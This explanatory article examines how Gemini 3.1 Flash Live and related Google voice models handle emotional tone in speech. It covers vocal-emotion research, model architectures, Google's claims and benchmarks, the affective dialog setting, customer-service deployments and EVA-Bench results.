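# Detection of tone and emotion in speech by Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

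## How a voice carries emotion and how a speech model receives it

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is an AI model from Google that holds spoken conversations in real time. Google released it in preview on 26 March 2026 and said that it was better than its predecessor at recognising pitch and pace, and at adjusting to users who sound frustrated or confused. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded it in September 2026, and Gemini 4 Live followed in December. Psychologists have spent about a century measuring how emotion affects the voice, and engineers have built speech emotion recognition systems, which assign an emotion label or score to a stretch of speech. Both groups have found limits on what any listener, human or machine, can learn from a voice.

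Delivery is how someone speaks, as opposed to which words they choose. Pitch is how high or low the voice sounds, measured by its fundamental frequency, the rate in hertz at which the vocal folds vibrate. Pace is speed, for example in syllables per second. Loudness rises with the energy of the sound wave, and pauses are the silences between stretches of speech. Voice quality includes most of the rest, such as whether a voice is harsh, breathy or trembling. Women's voices are mostly higher than men's, which makes a raw pitch reading hard to interpret on its own, so *On the Time Course of Vocal Emotion Recognition* rescales each speaker's pitch against the low end of that person's neutral speech.

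Scherer (2003), in *Vocal communication of emotion*, describes the usual assumption that arousal changes a speaker's breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and the movements of the mouth, which in turn change the sound of the voice. An angry voice tends to be loud, high and fast, while a sad voice tends to be quiet, low and slow, with longer silences. Fearful speech tends to be higher in pitch, and also faster when actors perform it. In *AlbEmo*, a set of Albanian recordings of the same sentences in seven emotional styles, sad clips last 3.7 seconds on average and fearful ones 2.8. One speaker took 4.8 seconds to say a sentence in a neutral voice and 2.5 seconds to say it in anger.

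There is much less evidence about how uncertainty affects the voice, since most researchers have studied only a handful of basic emotions. The closest state with its own body of research is anxiety. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a systematic review, links anxiety to longer pauses and a quieter voice, based on a single study. One study found that pitch correlated with self-reported anxiety, while two found no significant change in pitch. An uncertain speaker may not be anxious at all, so this research gives only weak support to any claim that a system can hear confusion.

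### From the sound back to the feeling

These tendencies describe how emotion changes the voice, but a listener has to infer the emotion from the sound, and one sound can have many causes. In *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification on vocal emotion*, pitch was higher than in each speaker's neutral sentences by 5.0 standard deviations in anger, 5.8 in fear, 7.2 in happiness and 4.0 in sadness, so a raised pitch fits all four. In *AlbEmo*, however, sadness had the lowest pitch of any style. Part of the difficulty is that a word like "anger" covers both explosive rage and cold, controlled anger, which Scherer points out sound quite different. *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* notes that stress also alters the voice, through shortness of breath and tight muscles, and therefore treats vocal cues as probabilistic.

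Speakers also differ greatly in how they express emotion. In *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023) collected 3,252 minutes of emotional speech from 432 people and fitted statistical models that predicted the intended emotion from seven acoustic factors. Their fullest model let the link between sound and emotion vary with the speaker, the speaker's sex and the speaker's culture. Only 20–25% of its prediction came from a mapping that everyone shared, and individual differences contributed most for every emotion except surprise. On the recordings used for fitting, the share classified correctly, averaged across emotions, rose from 40.8% with one shared mapping to 69.8% with the variable one. These are simple models, and a large neural network may well find regularities that seven factors miss. Still, a friend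 who knows how someone normally talks has an advantage that a voice assistant lacks with a new speaker.

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021), a meta-analysis of 37 cross-cultural studies, found that people recognise emotions in voices from other cultures at better than chance rates, but do better with voices from their own. Accuracy fell as the cultural distance between speaker and listener grew.

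Psychologists disagree about what this variation means. Basic emotion theorists hold that a few emotions have their own neural programs and characteristic expressions. Constructionists deny this hard-wired link and expect expression to vary widely with the person and the situation. Appraisal theorists trace each emotion to the way someone evaluates an event, so that a small change in the evaluation changes the response. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri consider their results compatible with all three theories, which suggests that the theories' predictions are rather loose. In *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) reviewed almost three decades of work and could not offer a definitive description of how any specific emotion sounds, a conclusion they called "unexpected and probably disappointing".

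Researchers disagree about the evidence as well as the theory. For most recordings, they know which emotion the speaker meant to convey but have no independent check on what the speaker felt. Listeners can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In an early experiment by Scherer on personality, most listeners judged people with resonant, warm, low-pitched voices to be emotionally stable, but the speakers' pitch was unrelated to their emotional stability.

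People are good at recognizing emotion in a voice. *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, a 2003 paper by Juslin and Laukka, reviewed 104 studies of the voice. On an index where guessing scores 0.50, listeners scored 0.90 with speakers from their own culture and 0.84 with speakers from another. A score of 0.89 corresponds to about 70% correct answers in a choice among five emotions. However, much of the speech came from people who were portraying an emotion on request.

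Fourteen years later, *The Mirror to Our Soul* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) tested spontaneous speech. Seventeen listeners heard 60 clips and chose among eight emotions or "other". On average, 72% of listeners picked the most popular answer when the emotion was intense, 58% when it was of medium intensity, and 46% when it was mild. These figures measure agreement among listeners, not accuracy, because for many clips nobody knew what the speaker had felt. If seventeen people guessed at random among the nine options, the most popular answer would still get roughly a quarter of the votes, so 46% is weaker agreement than it seems. Speech from someone mildly annoyed with a voice assistant belongs in the mild group.

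Many researchers prefer to place a voice on continuous scales rather than in categories such as anger, fear and sadness. Arousal runs from calm to agitated, valence from unpleasant to pleasant, and dominance from powerless to in control. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and usually high in arousal, but they differ in dominance. A voice conveys arousal far more readily than any other aspect of emotion. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) used two sets of acted recordings to calculate how much of the match between expressed and perceived emotion eight acoustic measures could account for. The measures accounted for 91% of the match for arousal in one set and 97% in the other. The figures were 58% and 37% for anger, 41% and 30% for fear, and 4% and 27% for happiness. Listeners still recognised happiness well enough, so the voice must have carried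 something that the eight measures missed.

Scherer suggests that pitch, energy and speech rate mostly indicate arousal, while the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions may lie more in voice quality and articulation. This bears directly on Google's wording, because a raised pitch and a quick pace would indicate that the user is worked up, but a system would need other cues to distinguish delight from fury.

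### One sentence through two designs

Suppose a caller says "No, everything is fine" calmly, in two seconds. In another call she says the same words while crying, with a shaking voice and a catch of breath in the middle that stretches the sentence to three seconds. Most people would react very differently to the two calls.

The Live API is Google's interface for streaming audio to its real-time models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies raw audio at 16,000 samples a second, with 16 bits per sample. At two bytes per sample, a second of speech takes up 32,000 bytes, so the calm sentence comes to 64,000 bytes and the tearful one to 96,000. This sampling rate preserves frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, far above the pitch of any speaking voice, and the shaking, the pace and the catch of breath all get through. Loudness is a less reliable cue, because it also depends on how far the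 caller is from the microphone.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser next turns the audio into text. Its output for both calls is "No, everything is fine.", which takes up 23 bytes. The calm recording was about 2,800 times as large, and the tearful one about 4,200 times. These ratios exaggerate the loss of meaning, because most of the data the recogniser discards has nothing to do with emotion, such as background noise and the exact shape of every vowel. But it discards the crying too. The text model therefore receives identical input in the two calls, and unless something earlier in the conversation sets them apart, any difference between its replies is due to chance. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud, possibly in a cheerful tone.

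*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) concludes that a cascaded system "cannot act on the voice by construction". This is true when the text model receives only a transcript. A developer can also run a speech emotion recogniser and pass its label, such as "distressed", to the text model along with the 23-byte transcript. The text model still has no access to the sound, so it cannot tell when the label is wrong.

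A speech-to-speech model does not first reduce speech to a transcript. In a common design, an audio encoder converts short slices of sound into long lists of numbers, a language model processes these much as it would process text, and another component turns the result into speech. The calm and tearful sentences can therefore produce different inputs to the language model, but the difference may be lost. Bartelds and colleagues relay two explanations from earlier research for why such models still rely on the words. The first is that developers often build them by adapting a language model trained only on text, and its reliance on words carries over. The second is that information about how the speaker sounded fades as it passes through the encoder's successive layers, and the language model ignores part of what survives.

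A speech-to-speech model need not label a speaker's emotion in order to reply. If the crying affects the reply, it may do so only by shifting thousands of internal numbers so that "Are you sure?" becomes a more likely answer than "Great, have a good day". A user or developer can ask the model to name the emotion, but its answer is a separate output that may not reflect whatever shaped the reply. An engineer who looks for a stored emotion score may find none even if the tone had an effect. The Live API can also supply a transcript of the user's speech, which Google Cloud describes as a "side channel" of the conversation, but this is of little help because a correct transcript would have the same words for both calls.

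The few details Google has disclosed about 3.1 Flash Live fit the second design. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), gives the full name as Gemini 3.1 Flash "with Native Audio Capabilities" and places it in a family of "natively multimodal" models, which handle several kinds of input directly. The model takes in audio, images, video and text, and puts out audio and text. Google based it on Gemini 3 Pro, and the card refers readers to that model's card for the architecture, training data and known limitations. It doesn't describe the audio encoder, or mention whether Google trained the model on speech with emotion labels or how tone is supposed to influence a reply. Google also offers a Live API setting called affective dialog, which adapts the response to the user's expression, but Google Cloud lists it as a feature without explaining how it works. Outsiders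 therefore have to infer how the model processes tone from its behavior.

### Expression, perception and use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people use uncertain cues to judge something they cannot observe directly. Scherer adapted it to the voice and valued it most for cases where communication breaks down, which can happen at several points. The emotion may leave no reliable trace in the sound. The trace may get lost on the way to the listener or in the listener's hearing. Or the listener may register it and draw the wrong conclusion.

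Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, turned this into three links that researchers can test on the same recording. The first is expression: the feeling has to be present in the sound, which human listeners or an independent emotion recogniser can confirm. The second is perception, and the test is to ask the model how the speaker sounds. The third is utilisation, or use, and here the question is whether the model does anything differently. (Scherer's third step ends with the listener's judgement. For an assistant that acts on people's behalf, what it does next matters more.)

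A model that handles a calm caller and a tearful one the same way may have missed the crying, or it may have detected it and not changed its behavior. Luo and colleagues call the first case "unperceived invariance" and the second "genuine robustness", and they argue that the first gives no evidence of how the model would behave if it could hear better. Robustness is desirable when the caller wants help with algebra, because an upset student should get the same correct answer as a calm one, but it is a failure on an emergency line if the model detects the crying and ends the call anyway.

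## What Google announced, documented and tested

In its launch post, Google DeepMind said Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had "improved tonal understanding". It gave details for only one product, Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, which businesses use to build shopping and support agents. The company wrote that in this product the model was more effective than its predecessor, 2.5 Flash Native Audio, at "recognizing acoustic nuances like pitch and pace" and better at "dynamically adjusting its response to users' expressions of frustration or confusion".

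In the same post, Google gave scores for multi-step tasks and for following instructions but none for tone, so "better" could mean a large gain or one that few callers would notice. Google also did not explain what an adjustment involves. A support agent might slow down, apologise, repeat a step in simpler words or pass the caller to a human, and callers might welcome only some of these.

Recognising pitch and pace is also much easier than recognising a feeling. A rising pitch can turn "You're open on Sunday" into a question, and a caller who slows down halfway through a phone number has probably not finished. A model that picked up these cues more reliably would hold smoother conversations even if it registered nothing about the caller's mood. Fortin and Schaeff (2026) promised developers smoother conversations on the same day, in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash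 Live*. They repeated the claim about pitch and pace for the preview model, which any developer could use, and did not limit it to the enterprise product. They also said that the model "better understands tone, emphasis and intent", but did not mention frustration or confusion.

Google's claim about frustration seems to refer to people who sound frustrated, because it comes straight after pitch and pace, but it would also be true of a model that had only become better at detecting complaints in words. A caller who says "This is the third time I've rung about this" has expressed frustration that a text model could respond to from a transcript.

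Google was even vaguer about the consumer app. 9to5Google quotes the company as saying that Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app, adjusts the length and tone of its answers "to match the moment". This could mean adjusting to the user's mood, or only to whether the user has asked for a recipe or a quick fact. Google also extended Search Live, its spoken search service, to more than 200 countries and territories at the launch, and Fortin and Schaeff put the number of supported languages above 90. None of these posts covers whether the model recognises tone equally well in all of those languages. That is a fair question, because people are less accurate at reading voices from other cultures than from their own.

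According to the launch post, Google marks all audio that 3.1 Flash Live generates with SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets software identify the speech as AI-generated. The watermark is not used to analyse the user's voice.

Press coverage made Google's claims stronger. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported that, according to Google, the model was "better at detecting pitch and emotions". The launch post mentions pitch but does not say that the model detects emotions. The technology site eWeek wrote that the model could now "pick up on whether you're frustrated or confused" by analysing how fast users talk and the tone they use. This combines Google's two sentences into a claim that the model infers frustration from pitch and pace. The inference is easy to draw from how Google placed the sentences, but Google did not state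 it, and a raised pitch fits happiness and fear as well as anger. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.1 Flash Live for More Natural Language Interactions* kept closer to Google's wording but left out the enterprise product, so a claim about customer service agents became one about the model in general.

### The affective dialog setting

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did not support affective dialog, Google's existing setting for responding to a user's tone. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, developers turn on affective dialog by choosing a particular beta version of the interface and setting `enable_affective_dialog` to true in the message that opens a session, before the user has spoken.

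In its developer manual for the new model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, Google lists affective dialogue, the feature it had built for responding to tone, as "not yet supported" and tells developers moving from the 2.5 model to remove the setting from their code. It says the same about proactive audio, which lets a model stay silent when a remark is not relevant to it. Yet Google opens the manual by advertising "acoustic nuance detection". Developers who upgraded in March therefore lost affective dialogue, even though Google called the new model better with tone.

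Both statements can be true, because a shaking voice may change a speech-to-speech model's reply whether or not the setting is on. Google's guide does not explain how the setting works. It might add an instruction to pay attention to the user's mood, select a differently trained version of the model, or do something else. If it only strengthens a tendency the model already has, 3.1 Flash Live could respond to tone without it, and could even do so better than its predecessor.

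The enterprise product may also differ from the preview. Google could have given its customer service agents extra instructions, a separate emotion recogniser or a version of the model with affective dialog enabled. The launch post, the manual and the model card do not describe how Google set up that product. A developer who finds that the preview does not respond to an irritated voice has therefore not refuted the claim about the enterprise product, and a good experience with a company's phone agent would be weak evidence about the preview.

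Google wrote that the new model was better than 2.5 Flash Native Audio, but did not say whether the older model had affective dialog turned on in that comparison. If it was off, a business that had been using the setting might have found the new model no better at handling upset callers, or even worse.

The manual contradicts coverage that credited the model with affective dialogue. An article by the data science site Analytics Vidhya presented it, along with proactive audio, as a feature of 3.1 Flash Live. The mistake probably came from Google Cloud's documentation, which lists both under the key features of the Live API, in words similar to the article's. Only a table further down shows which models support them.

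Some behavior that looks like sensitivity to mood also has a simpler cause. For example, the model stops talking when a caller interrupts, which an exasperated caller may take as tact. In the guide, Google attributes this to voice activity detection, a component that detects when a person is speaking. When it detects an interruption, the system cancels the rest of the reply, and it would do the same for a cheerful caller. To show that the model had responded to the exasperation, a tester would have to compare interruptions that differed only in tone.

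The manual's "not yet" suggested that support would come. In the later version of the guide, however, Google calls 3.1 Flash Live a "legacy preview model" and recommends that developers switch to Gemini 3.8 Live. It compares the models on thinking, function calling and other points, but not on affective dialog. Unless Google added the setting between those two documents, any researcher who has tested 3.1 Flash Live through the Live API has done so without affective dialog.

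### Three benchmarks

Google published the model card on launch day, with results from three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks have scores at two thinking levels, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. A companion document, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), lists each score beside that of the December 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash Native Audio.

| Benchmark | Who ran it | 3.1, high thinking | 3.1, minimal thinking | 2.5, high thinking | 2.5, minimal thinking |
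|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge | Scale AI | 36.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Big Bench Audio | Artificial Analysis | 95.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% | 69% |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Google | 90.8% | not given | 71.5% | not given |

The pairing in the last two columns is approximate, because the 2.5 model had an adjustable thinking budget instead of named levels.

The default thinking level is minimal, which Google chose to keep delays short. The Decoder, citing the testing company Artificial Analysis, reported that the model took 2.98 seconds to respond at high thinking and 0.96 seconds at minimal. Three seconds is a long silence on the phone, particularly for a caller who is already annoyed, so developers of voice agents have good reason to keep the default. However, both scores that Google quoted in the text of its launch post are for high thinking.

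Audio MultiChallenge consists of long spoken conversations. According to the card, it tests whether a model follows instructions, stays consistent, uses what the speaker said earlier and copes when people correct themselves mid-sentence. At minimal thinking, the new model almost doubled its predecessor's score. It led the card's chart of competitors only at high thinking, with 36.1% against 34.7% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5. At its default setting, it scored 26.8%.

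Of the three benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing Google's claim about confusion. Confused people hesitate, start again and change their minds, and a model that can follow them will probably serve them better. But a model could do this without detecting that the speaker was confused, and it could get a full score for a correct answer without changing its brisk manner.

Big Bench Audio is harder to interpret because Google describes it in two ways, neither of which mentions emotion. The model card's text describes it as 1,000 recordings, ranging from speech to natural sounds, each paired with a written question. It lists the skills involved as captioning audio, understanding speech, understanding a scene from its sounds, identifying accents and languages, and recognising sounds. The chart on the same card labels the scores "Speech Reasoning", which is a different ability from distinguishing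 accents or sounds.

The new model's score at the default setting, minimal thinking, is also unimpressive. It got 70.5%, the lowest of the eight results in the card's chart, although the chart includes the 2.5 model only at high thinking. With both models at minimal thinking, the new one led by 1.5 points, or 15 recordings out of 1,000. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a margin of error of about four points on that difference, so the lead may be due to chance. At high thinking the lead was 5.2 points, which means that most of the measured progress on this benchmark disappears when the model answers at the speed Google recommends for conversation.

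ComplexFuncBench Audio measures how well a model carries out a series of dependent actions, such as the steps in booking a trip. The original benchmark was entirely in text, so Google used software to read each prompt aloud. It ran the test itself and scored the results with the benchmark's published method. The recordings contained no human speakers, and the words alone gave the model everything it needed, so a cascaded system with a perfect speech recogniser would have been at no disadvantage. The rise from 71.5% to 90.8% is impressive and matters to businesses that take bookings, but it provides no evidence about tone.

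As Google describes them, then, none of the three benchmarks tests whether the model recognises emotion or responds well to it. This does not mean that Google never measured either. The claims in the launch post are comparisons with an earlier model, so someone at the company presumably compared the two, perhaps by having people rate recorded calls. Google DeepMind also mentions in the card that staff and automated systems evaluated the model throughout its training. But the company did not publish a method or a result for tone in the March card, and outsiders cannot judge a comparison that they cannot see. (Other organisations have since tested the model on how it replies to a speaker's tone.)

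The card's safety policies do not address emotion detection either. They cover six kinds of harmful output, including hate speech, harassment, encouragement of violence and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, whereas the main worry about emotion recognition is what a system infers about the speaker. A later edition may contain more on the subject, since Google DeepMind's index *Model cards* dates the latest update to 15 April 2026 and lists Flash Live together with a text-to-speech model.

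### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

The March claims were modest compared with what Google had said about Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Google introduced native audio for that model around its I/O developer conference in 2025, *Gemini API I/O updates* said the model "responds appropriately to a user's emotional expression and tone". Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* went further, saying that models using affective dialog understand users' emotional expressions as well as respond to them. In a promotional post about the Live API, Google Cloud invited readers to imagine an agent that "captures the emotion in their voice", an ability it attributed to 2.5 Flash Native Audio. The post already claimed that the model used pitch and pace to work out "intent and tone".

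Google claimed that 3.1 Flash Live improved on an ability it had already advertised. Its wording was narrower this time, mentioning "pitch and pace", which describe delivery, rather than "emotion", which describes the speaker. Google may have been careful, or it may have left out emotion because the new model lacked affective dialog. Press reports that the new model detected emotions were closer to Google's marketing for the old model than to its marketing for the new one.

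In *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, Xu and Sainath announced an update to 2.5 Flash Native Audio and named three areas of progress: handling complex workflows, following users' instructions and holding natural conversations. The first two are close to what the benchmarks for 3.1 Flash Live measured a few months later. They are also easier to score than tone, because people can disagree about whether a reply was sympathetic enough but not about whether a booking went through.

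After 3.1 Flash Live launched without affective dialog, developers who wanted the setting could still use 2.5 Flash Native Audio. Google had made that model generally available on 12 December 2025. It withdrew an early preview of the model on 19 March 2026, a week before launching 3.1 Flash Live, but Google Cloud lists 13 December 2026 as the discontinuation date for the generally available version.

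The setting returned with Gemini 3.8 Live. Google Cloud's table of Live API models lists affective dialog for both 3.8 Live and 2.5 Flash Native Audio, but does not include 3.1 Flash Live. Google Cloud recommends the 2.5 model for agents that need "emotional tone" and leaves this phrase out of its otherwise similar description of 3.8 Live. Since both models have the setting, the difference may only be in the wording.

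Google announced Gemini 3.8 Live and a companion model for harder problems on 15 September 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026), which describes them as "built for natural conversation". On its product page, *Live dialogue*, Google DeepMind promises "major leaps" over Gemini 3.1. It says the models can reason about a difficult question while they talk, handle order numbers and email addresses reliably, and ignore background chatter. Its closest claim about tone is that they understand "the rhythm of speech", but it links this to turn-taking, meaning knowing when to talk and when to stay silent. The page does not say that the models recognise a user's emotions.

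On the same page, Google makes a stronger claim about delivery for a translation model, 3.5 Live Translate, which it says preserves a speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch in the translated speech. To do this, the model must carry a good deal of acoustic detail from input to output, but it doesn't need to interpret that detail, just as a mimic can reproduce an angry sentence in a language he doesn't speak.

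When 3.1 Flash Live called an outside tool, for instance to look up an order, it could not start its reply until the tool returned a result. According to Google, 3.8 Live can by default continue the conversation while it waits. This may be the most useful change for frustrated callers, though it has nothing to do with emotion. A business that switched models and then received fewer angry calls might credit better emotional understanding when its customers had only spent less time waiting in silence.

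Speed was also the main theme when Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, summarised the two new models as offering "faster, natural audio". McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reported for the news site Android Authority that the model starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, more than three times as fast as 3.8 Live. Google cited the model's score of 79.6% on Tau Voice V2, about 14% better than the previous model's, as evidence that it had kept its reasoning quality at that speed. Developers can set the thinking level, as they could with 3.1 Flash Live.

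The other additions McNeal lists concern how the model sounds and what it can show. Developers can replicate a custom voice or choose from more than 2,000 preset ones, and the Gemini app gets new voices with local accents from six countries. His article includes no claim or score for detecting how a user sounds. If Google tested this for either of the newer models, the results are most likely in their model cards. Google DeepMind dates the card for the 3.8 audio models to 24 September 2026. TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Live Translate*, dates the card for Gemini 4 Audio to 2 December. Google Cloud's table does not yet include Gemini 4 Live, so it does not show whether the newest model supports affective dialog.

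## Use in assistants and customer service

Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in two consumer products, Gemini Live and Search Live. Google DeepMind said that Gemini Live could now follow a conversation for twice as long as before, which should mean users repeat themselves less, whether or not the model detects their tone. Developers could use the model through the Live API, and businesses could use it through Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience.

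Google has since announced features that let people manage their email inbox by voice. The August announcement, *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026), also reported that 63% of users talk to Gemini out loud. If an assistant that can handle email misjudges someone's mood, it might do something the user didn't want rather than just give an awkward reply.

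Businesses build their phone agents in Google's Customer Experience Agent Studio. According to Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio release notes*, 3.1 Flash Live became the studio's main model for spoken conversation on 17 April 2026. The entry describes this as a change of name from "gemini-3-flash-native-audio", so businesses may have been using the same model before that date. On the same day, Google Cloud added an option to run tools, such as a bill lookup, in the background, which the Live API preview of 3.1 Flash Live lacked. If this option works with the model in the studio, callers to a business's phone agent may wait in silence less often than users of an app built on the preview.

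### What the named customers have published

The launch post reports "positive feedback" on the model from Verizon, The Home Depot and LiveKit. It includes no figures from them and summarises their feedback as praise for more natural conversation, which could refer to speed, voice quality or tone.

The Home Depot has published the most about this use. In April, The Home Depot (2026) reported on a pilot in 50 stores, where AI agents answered the phone and worked out why a customer was calling "in just 10 seconds". It said this got customers to a solution four times faster than a traditional phone menu. In Chain Store Age's *EXCLUSIVE Q&A*, Jordan Broggi, the executive in charge of customer experience, was more cautious, saying it took "as little as 10 seconds", which sounds like a best case. Broggi said that the agents would reach all US stores by the end of 2026 and that callers could always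 ask for a person. A phone menu is easy to improve on, because an agent can be faster just by understanding the sentence "I want to know if my order is ready", whatever the caller's tone. The company also reported higher job satisfaction among staff in the pilot stores, but gave no satisfaction figure for callers.

Verizon uses Google's technology on a larger scale. Google Cloud (2026) announced in August that Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience handled most of Verizon's inbound consumer calls and chats, and had brought "measurable improvements" in customer satisfaction and in the share of problems resolved automatically. It did not publish the measurements or name the model. Verizon's customers were already talking to Gemini-based agents by April 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025), well before 3.1 Flash Live existed, so any improvement would be hard to attribute to this model even if the measurements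 were published.

LiveKit, which Google lists as an integration partner, supplies software that other companies use to build voice agents. It praised the model but warned in its developer manual, *Gemini Live API plugin*, that several LiveKit functions did not work with 3.1 Flash Live. Developers could not use them to change an agent's instructions during a call or to pass the caller to another AI agent with different instructions. In a thread on LiveKit's forum, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live not working with LiveKit Agents 1.5.1*, a contributor relayed word from the company's technology chief that Google's Gemini team considered the limitation temporary. Basic conversation and tool calls worked normally.

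Other companies have published numbers for the wider Google system. Google Cloud's *AT&T elevates customer experience with Gemini Enterprise for CX and BigQuery* credits the system with resolving 20% more inquiries automatically, and Google Cloud's *Cox Communications* reports a 17% rise in problems solved at first contact. These gains came from whole systems that included new databases and procedures, and neither company attributed them to tone. The closest thing to a result for a single voice model comes from 11Sight, a company that makes sales and booking agents and adopted the predecessor, 2.5 Flash Native Audio. Google Cloud quotes 11Sight's technology chief as saying that its call resolution rate rose from 40% in February to 60% in November after it adopted the model. There was no comparison group, and other improvements to the agents during those nine months could also have raised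 the rate.

Neither Google nor these three companies have published figures for 3.1 Flash Live on transfers to staff, repeat calls or caller satisfaction. No public outcome data therefore supports the claim that it adjusts better to frustrated callers.

### How an agent responds to frustration

To make an agent treat frustrated callers differently, a developer starts with the system instruction, a text the model receives before the call begins. It might read: "If the caller sounds frustrated, stop explaining, offer one concrete next step, and ask whether they would like to speak to a person." This instruction doesn't define what counts as sounding frustrated, so that depends on the model. Human listeners often disagree about mild emotion, so two developers who use this instruction could reasonably expect different behavior.

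The second part is a rule for handing the call to a person. Google Cloud's *User guide* for supervisors gives a simple one, in which the agent ends its part of the call when a customer asks for a live agent. A transcript is enough to apply this rule. A developer can add other triggers that are equally easy to check, such as a customer explaining the problem twice or a lookup failing. Only a trigger for customers who sound distressed needs the audio.

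The model acts through tool calls. It sends a request to another program, which might open a bill or issue a refund, and the program returns a result. Transfers work the same way. Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio handoff* describes a tool called `end_session`, to which the agent supplies a reason, a message for the caller and a phone number. The reason in the example is "Billing issue". A developer could instruct the model to write "caller sounded upset" when appropriate and count how often it does, but the model might also give that reason when the caller's words rather than tone prompted the transfer.

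Google also sells separate software that scans the agent's calls for signs of trouble, including negative sentiment, and shows the flagged calls to a human supervisor, who can step in. The user guide suggests testing it by calling the agent and expressing negative sentiments until the call appears on the supervisor's screen. Most people would do this with angry words in an angry voice, so the test would not show whether the software analyses the words, the voice or both.

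According to Google Cloud, its software at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, detects long silences and the customer's tone of voice during difficult calls, then coaches the employee on the line. Laws on monitoring customers and staff may limit this practice. TELUS says it now resolves issues 87% faster, but that figure covers its whole system, including the 30% of calls that AI agents handle by themselves.

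### A billing call

Suppose a phone company gives its agent three tools. One opens a customer's account, one issues credits of up to $30, and the third is `end_session`. The company instructs the agent to check the bill before discussing it, to ask a question if the caller sounds doubtful, and to transfer anyone who asks for a person.

The caller begins by saying, in an even tone, that her bill is $84 instead of the usual $60. A transcript would be enough for the agent to identify this as a billing problem. The agent calls the account tool, and the caller may hear nothing for a few seconds until the result arrives.

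The agent tells her that the account shows a $24 charge for using her phone abroad. She answers "Right", slowly and with a falling pitch. In a transcript, "Right" looks like agreement, so a cascaded agent would probably ask whether she needed anything else. An agent that registered her tone might instead ask whether she had been abroad that week. She may only have been writing down the amount, but then the question would be only a minor inconvenience.

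Next she says, "I wasn't abroad, and I told someone that on Monday." A transcript is enough again, because her words show that she disputes the charge, has called before, and has reason to be annoyed. The agent checks the account, finds that her phone had connected to a mast just across the border from her home, and offers to credit the $24.

Then the credit tool returns an error, and the agent tells her that the refund needs approval and may take a month. She sighs and says "Great". A good text model might identify possible sarcasm, since few people are pleased about a delay, but the sigh makes the sarcasm much clearer. The agent offers to connect her to someone who can approve the credit immediately.

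She says yes, and the agent calls `end_session`. It needs only the word "yes" to do this. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent to human agent transfers* explains that staff can see the conversation history when a virtual agent transfers a call, so the employee who picks up can read what has happened, and the caller doesn't have to tell her story a third time. If the history is a plain transcript, however, the employee will see that she said "Great" but won't know that she sighed.

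The caller's vocal delivery was useful at two of the five steps in this invented call. Whether she was owed $24 and whether anyone could pay it depended on the account record, the credit tool and an employee with the authority to approve a refund, not on how she spoke.

### Sympathy and solutions

The best argument for an agent that notices tone is that many people don't complain in words. If the caller had said "Right" and hung up, she would have paid a charge she did not owe or called again the next day. An agent that asked one more question would have found the error while she was still on the line. An agent could also use tone to recognize when an explanation isn't helping and stop repeating it.

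However, a business can achieve much of this without analysing anyone's voice. Fisher (2026), in *Google Cloud and Verizon Double Down on AI-Powered Customer Experience*, argues that customers care whether a call is quick and accurate and whether they have to repeat themselves. To reduce repetition, AT&T gave its agents a 60-day memory, and Cox passed the full context to staff during transfers. Both methods work equally well for calm and angry customers.

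The agent may also soothe callers instead of solving their problems, since an apology is free and a credit costs the company $24. If a company judges its agents by how callers sound at the end of a call, an agent that calms people down and refunds nothing will score well. Polite customers may also wait longer if the agent transfers angry callers sooner. A company can guard against this by also tracking whether it fixed the problem and whether the customer called again.

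An independent benchmark tests whether the model completes callers' tasks. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested 12 voice systems for ServiceNow, a business software company, using 213 scenarios in airline customer service, healthcare human resources, and IT support. In each scenario, a simulated caller with a goal and a personality has a spoken conversation with the agent. Every system attempted every scenario five times. Automated checks discarded and reran conversations in which the simulated caller strayed from its goal.

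To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the company's database in exactly the right state, keep to the policies and facts it had been given, and say codes and amounts correctly. The table compares 3.1 Flash Live with OpenAI's speech-to-speech model and the most accurate cascaded system.

| System | Average pass rate | Passed at least once in five attempts | Estimated chance of passing all five |
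|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 29.2% | 55.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 (cascaded) | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |

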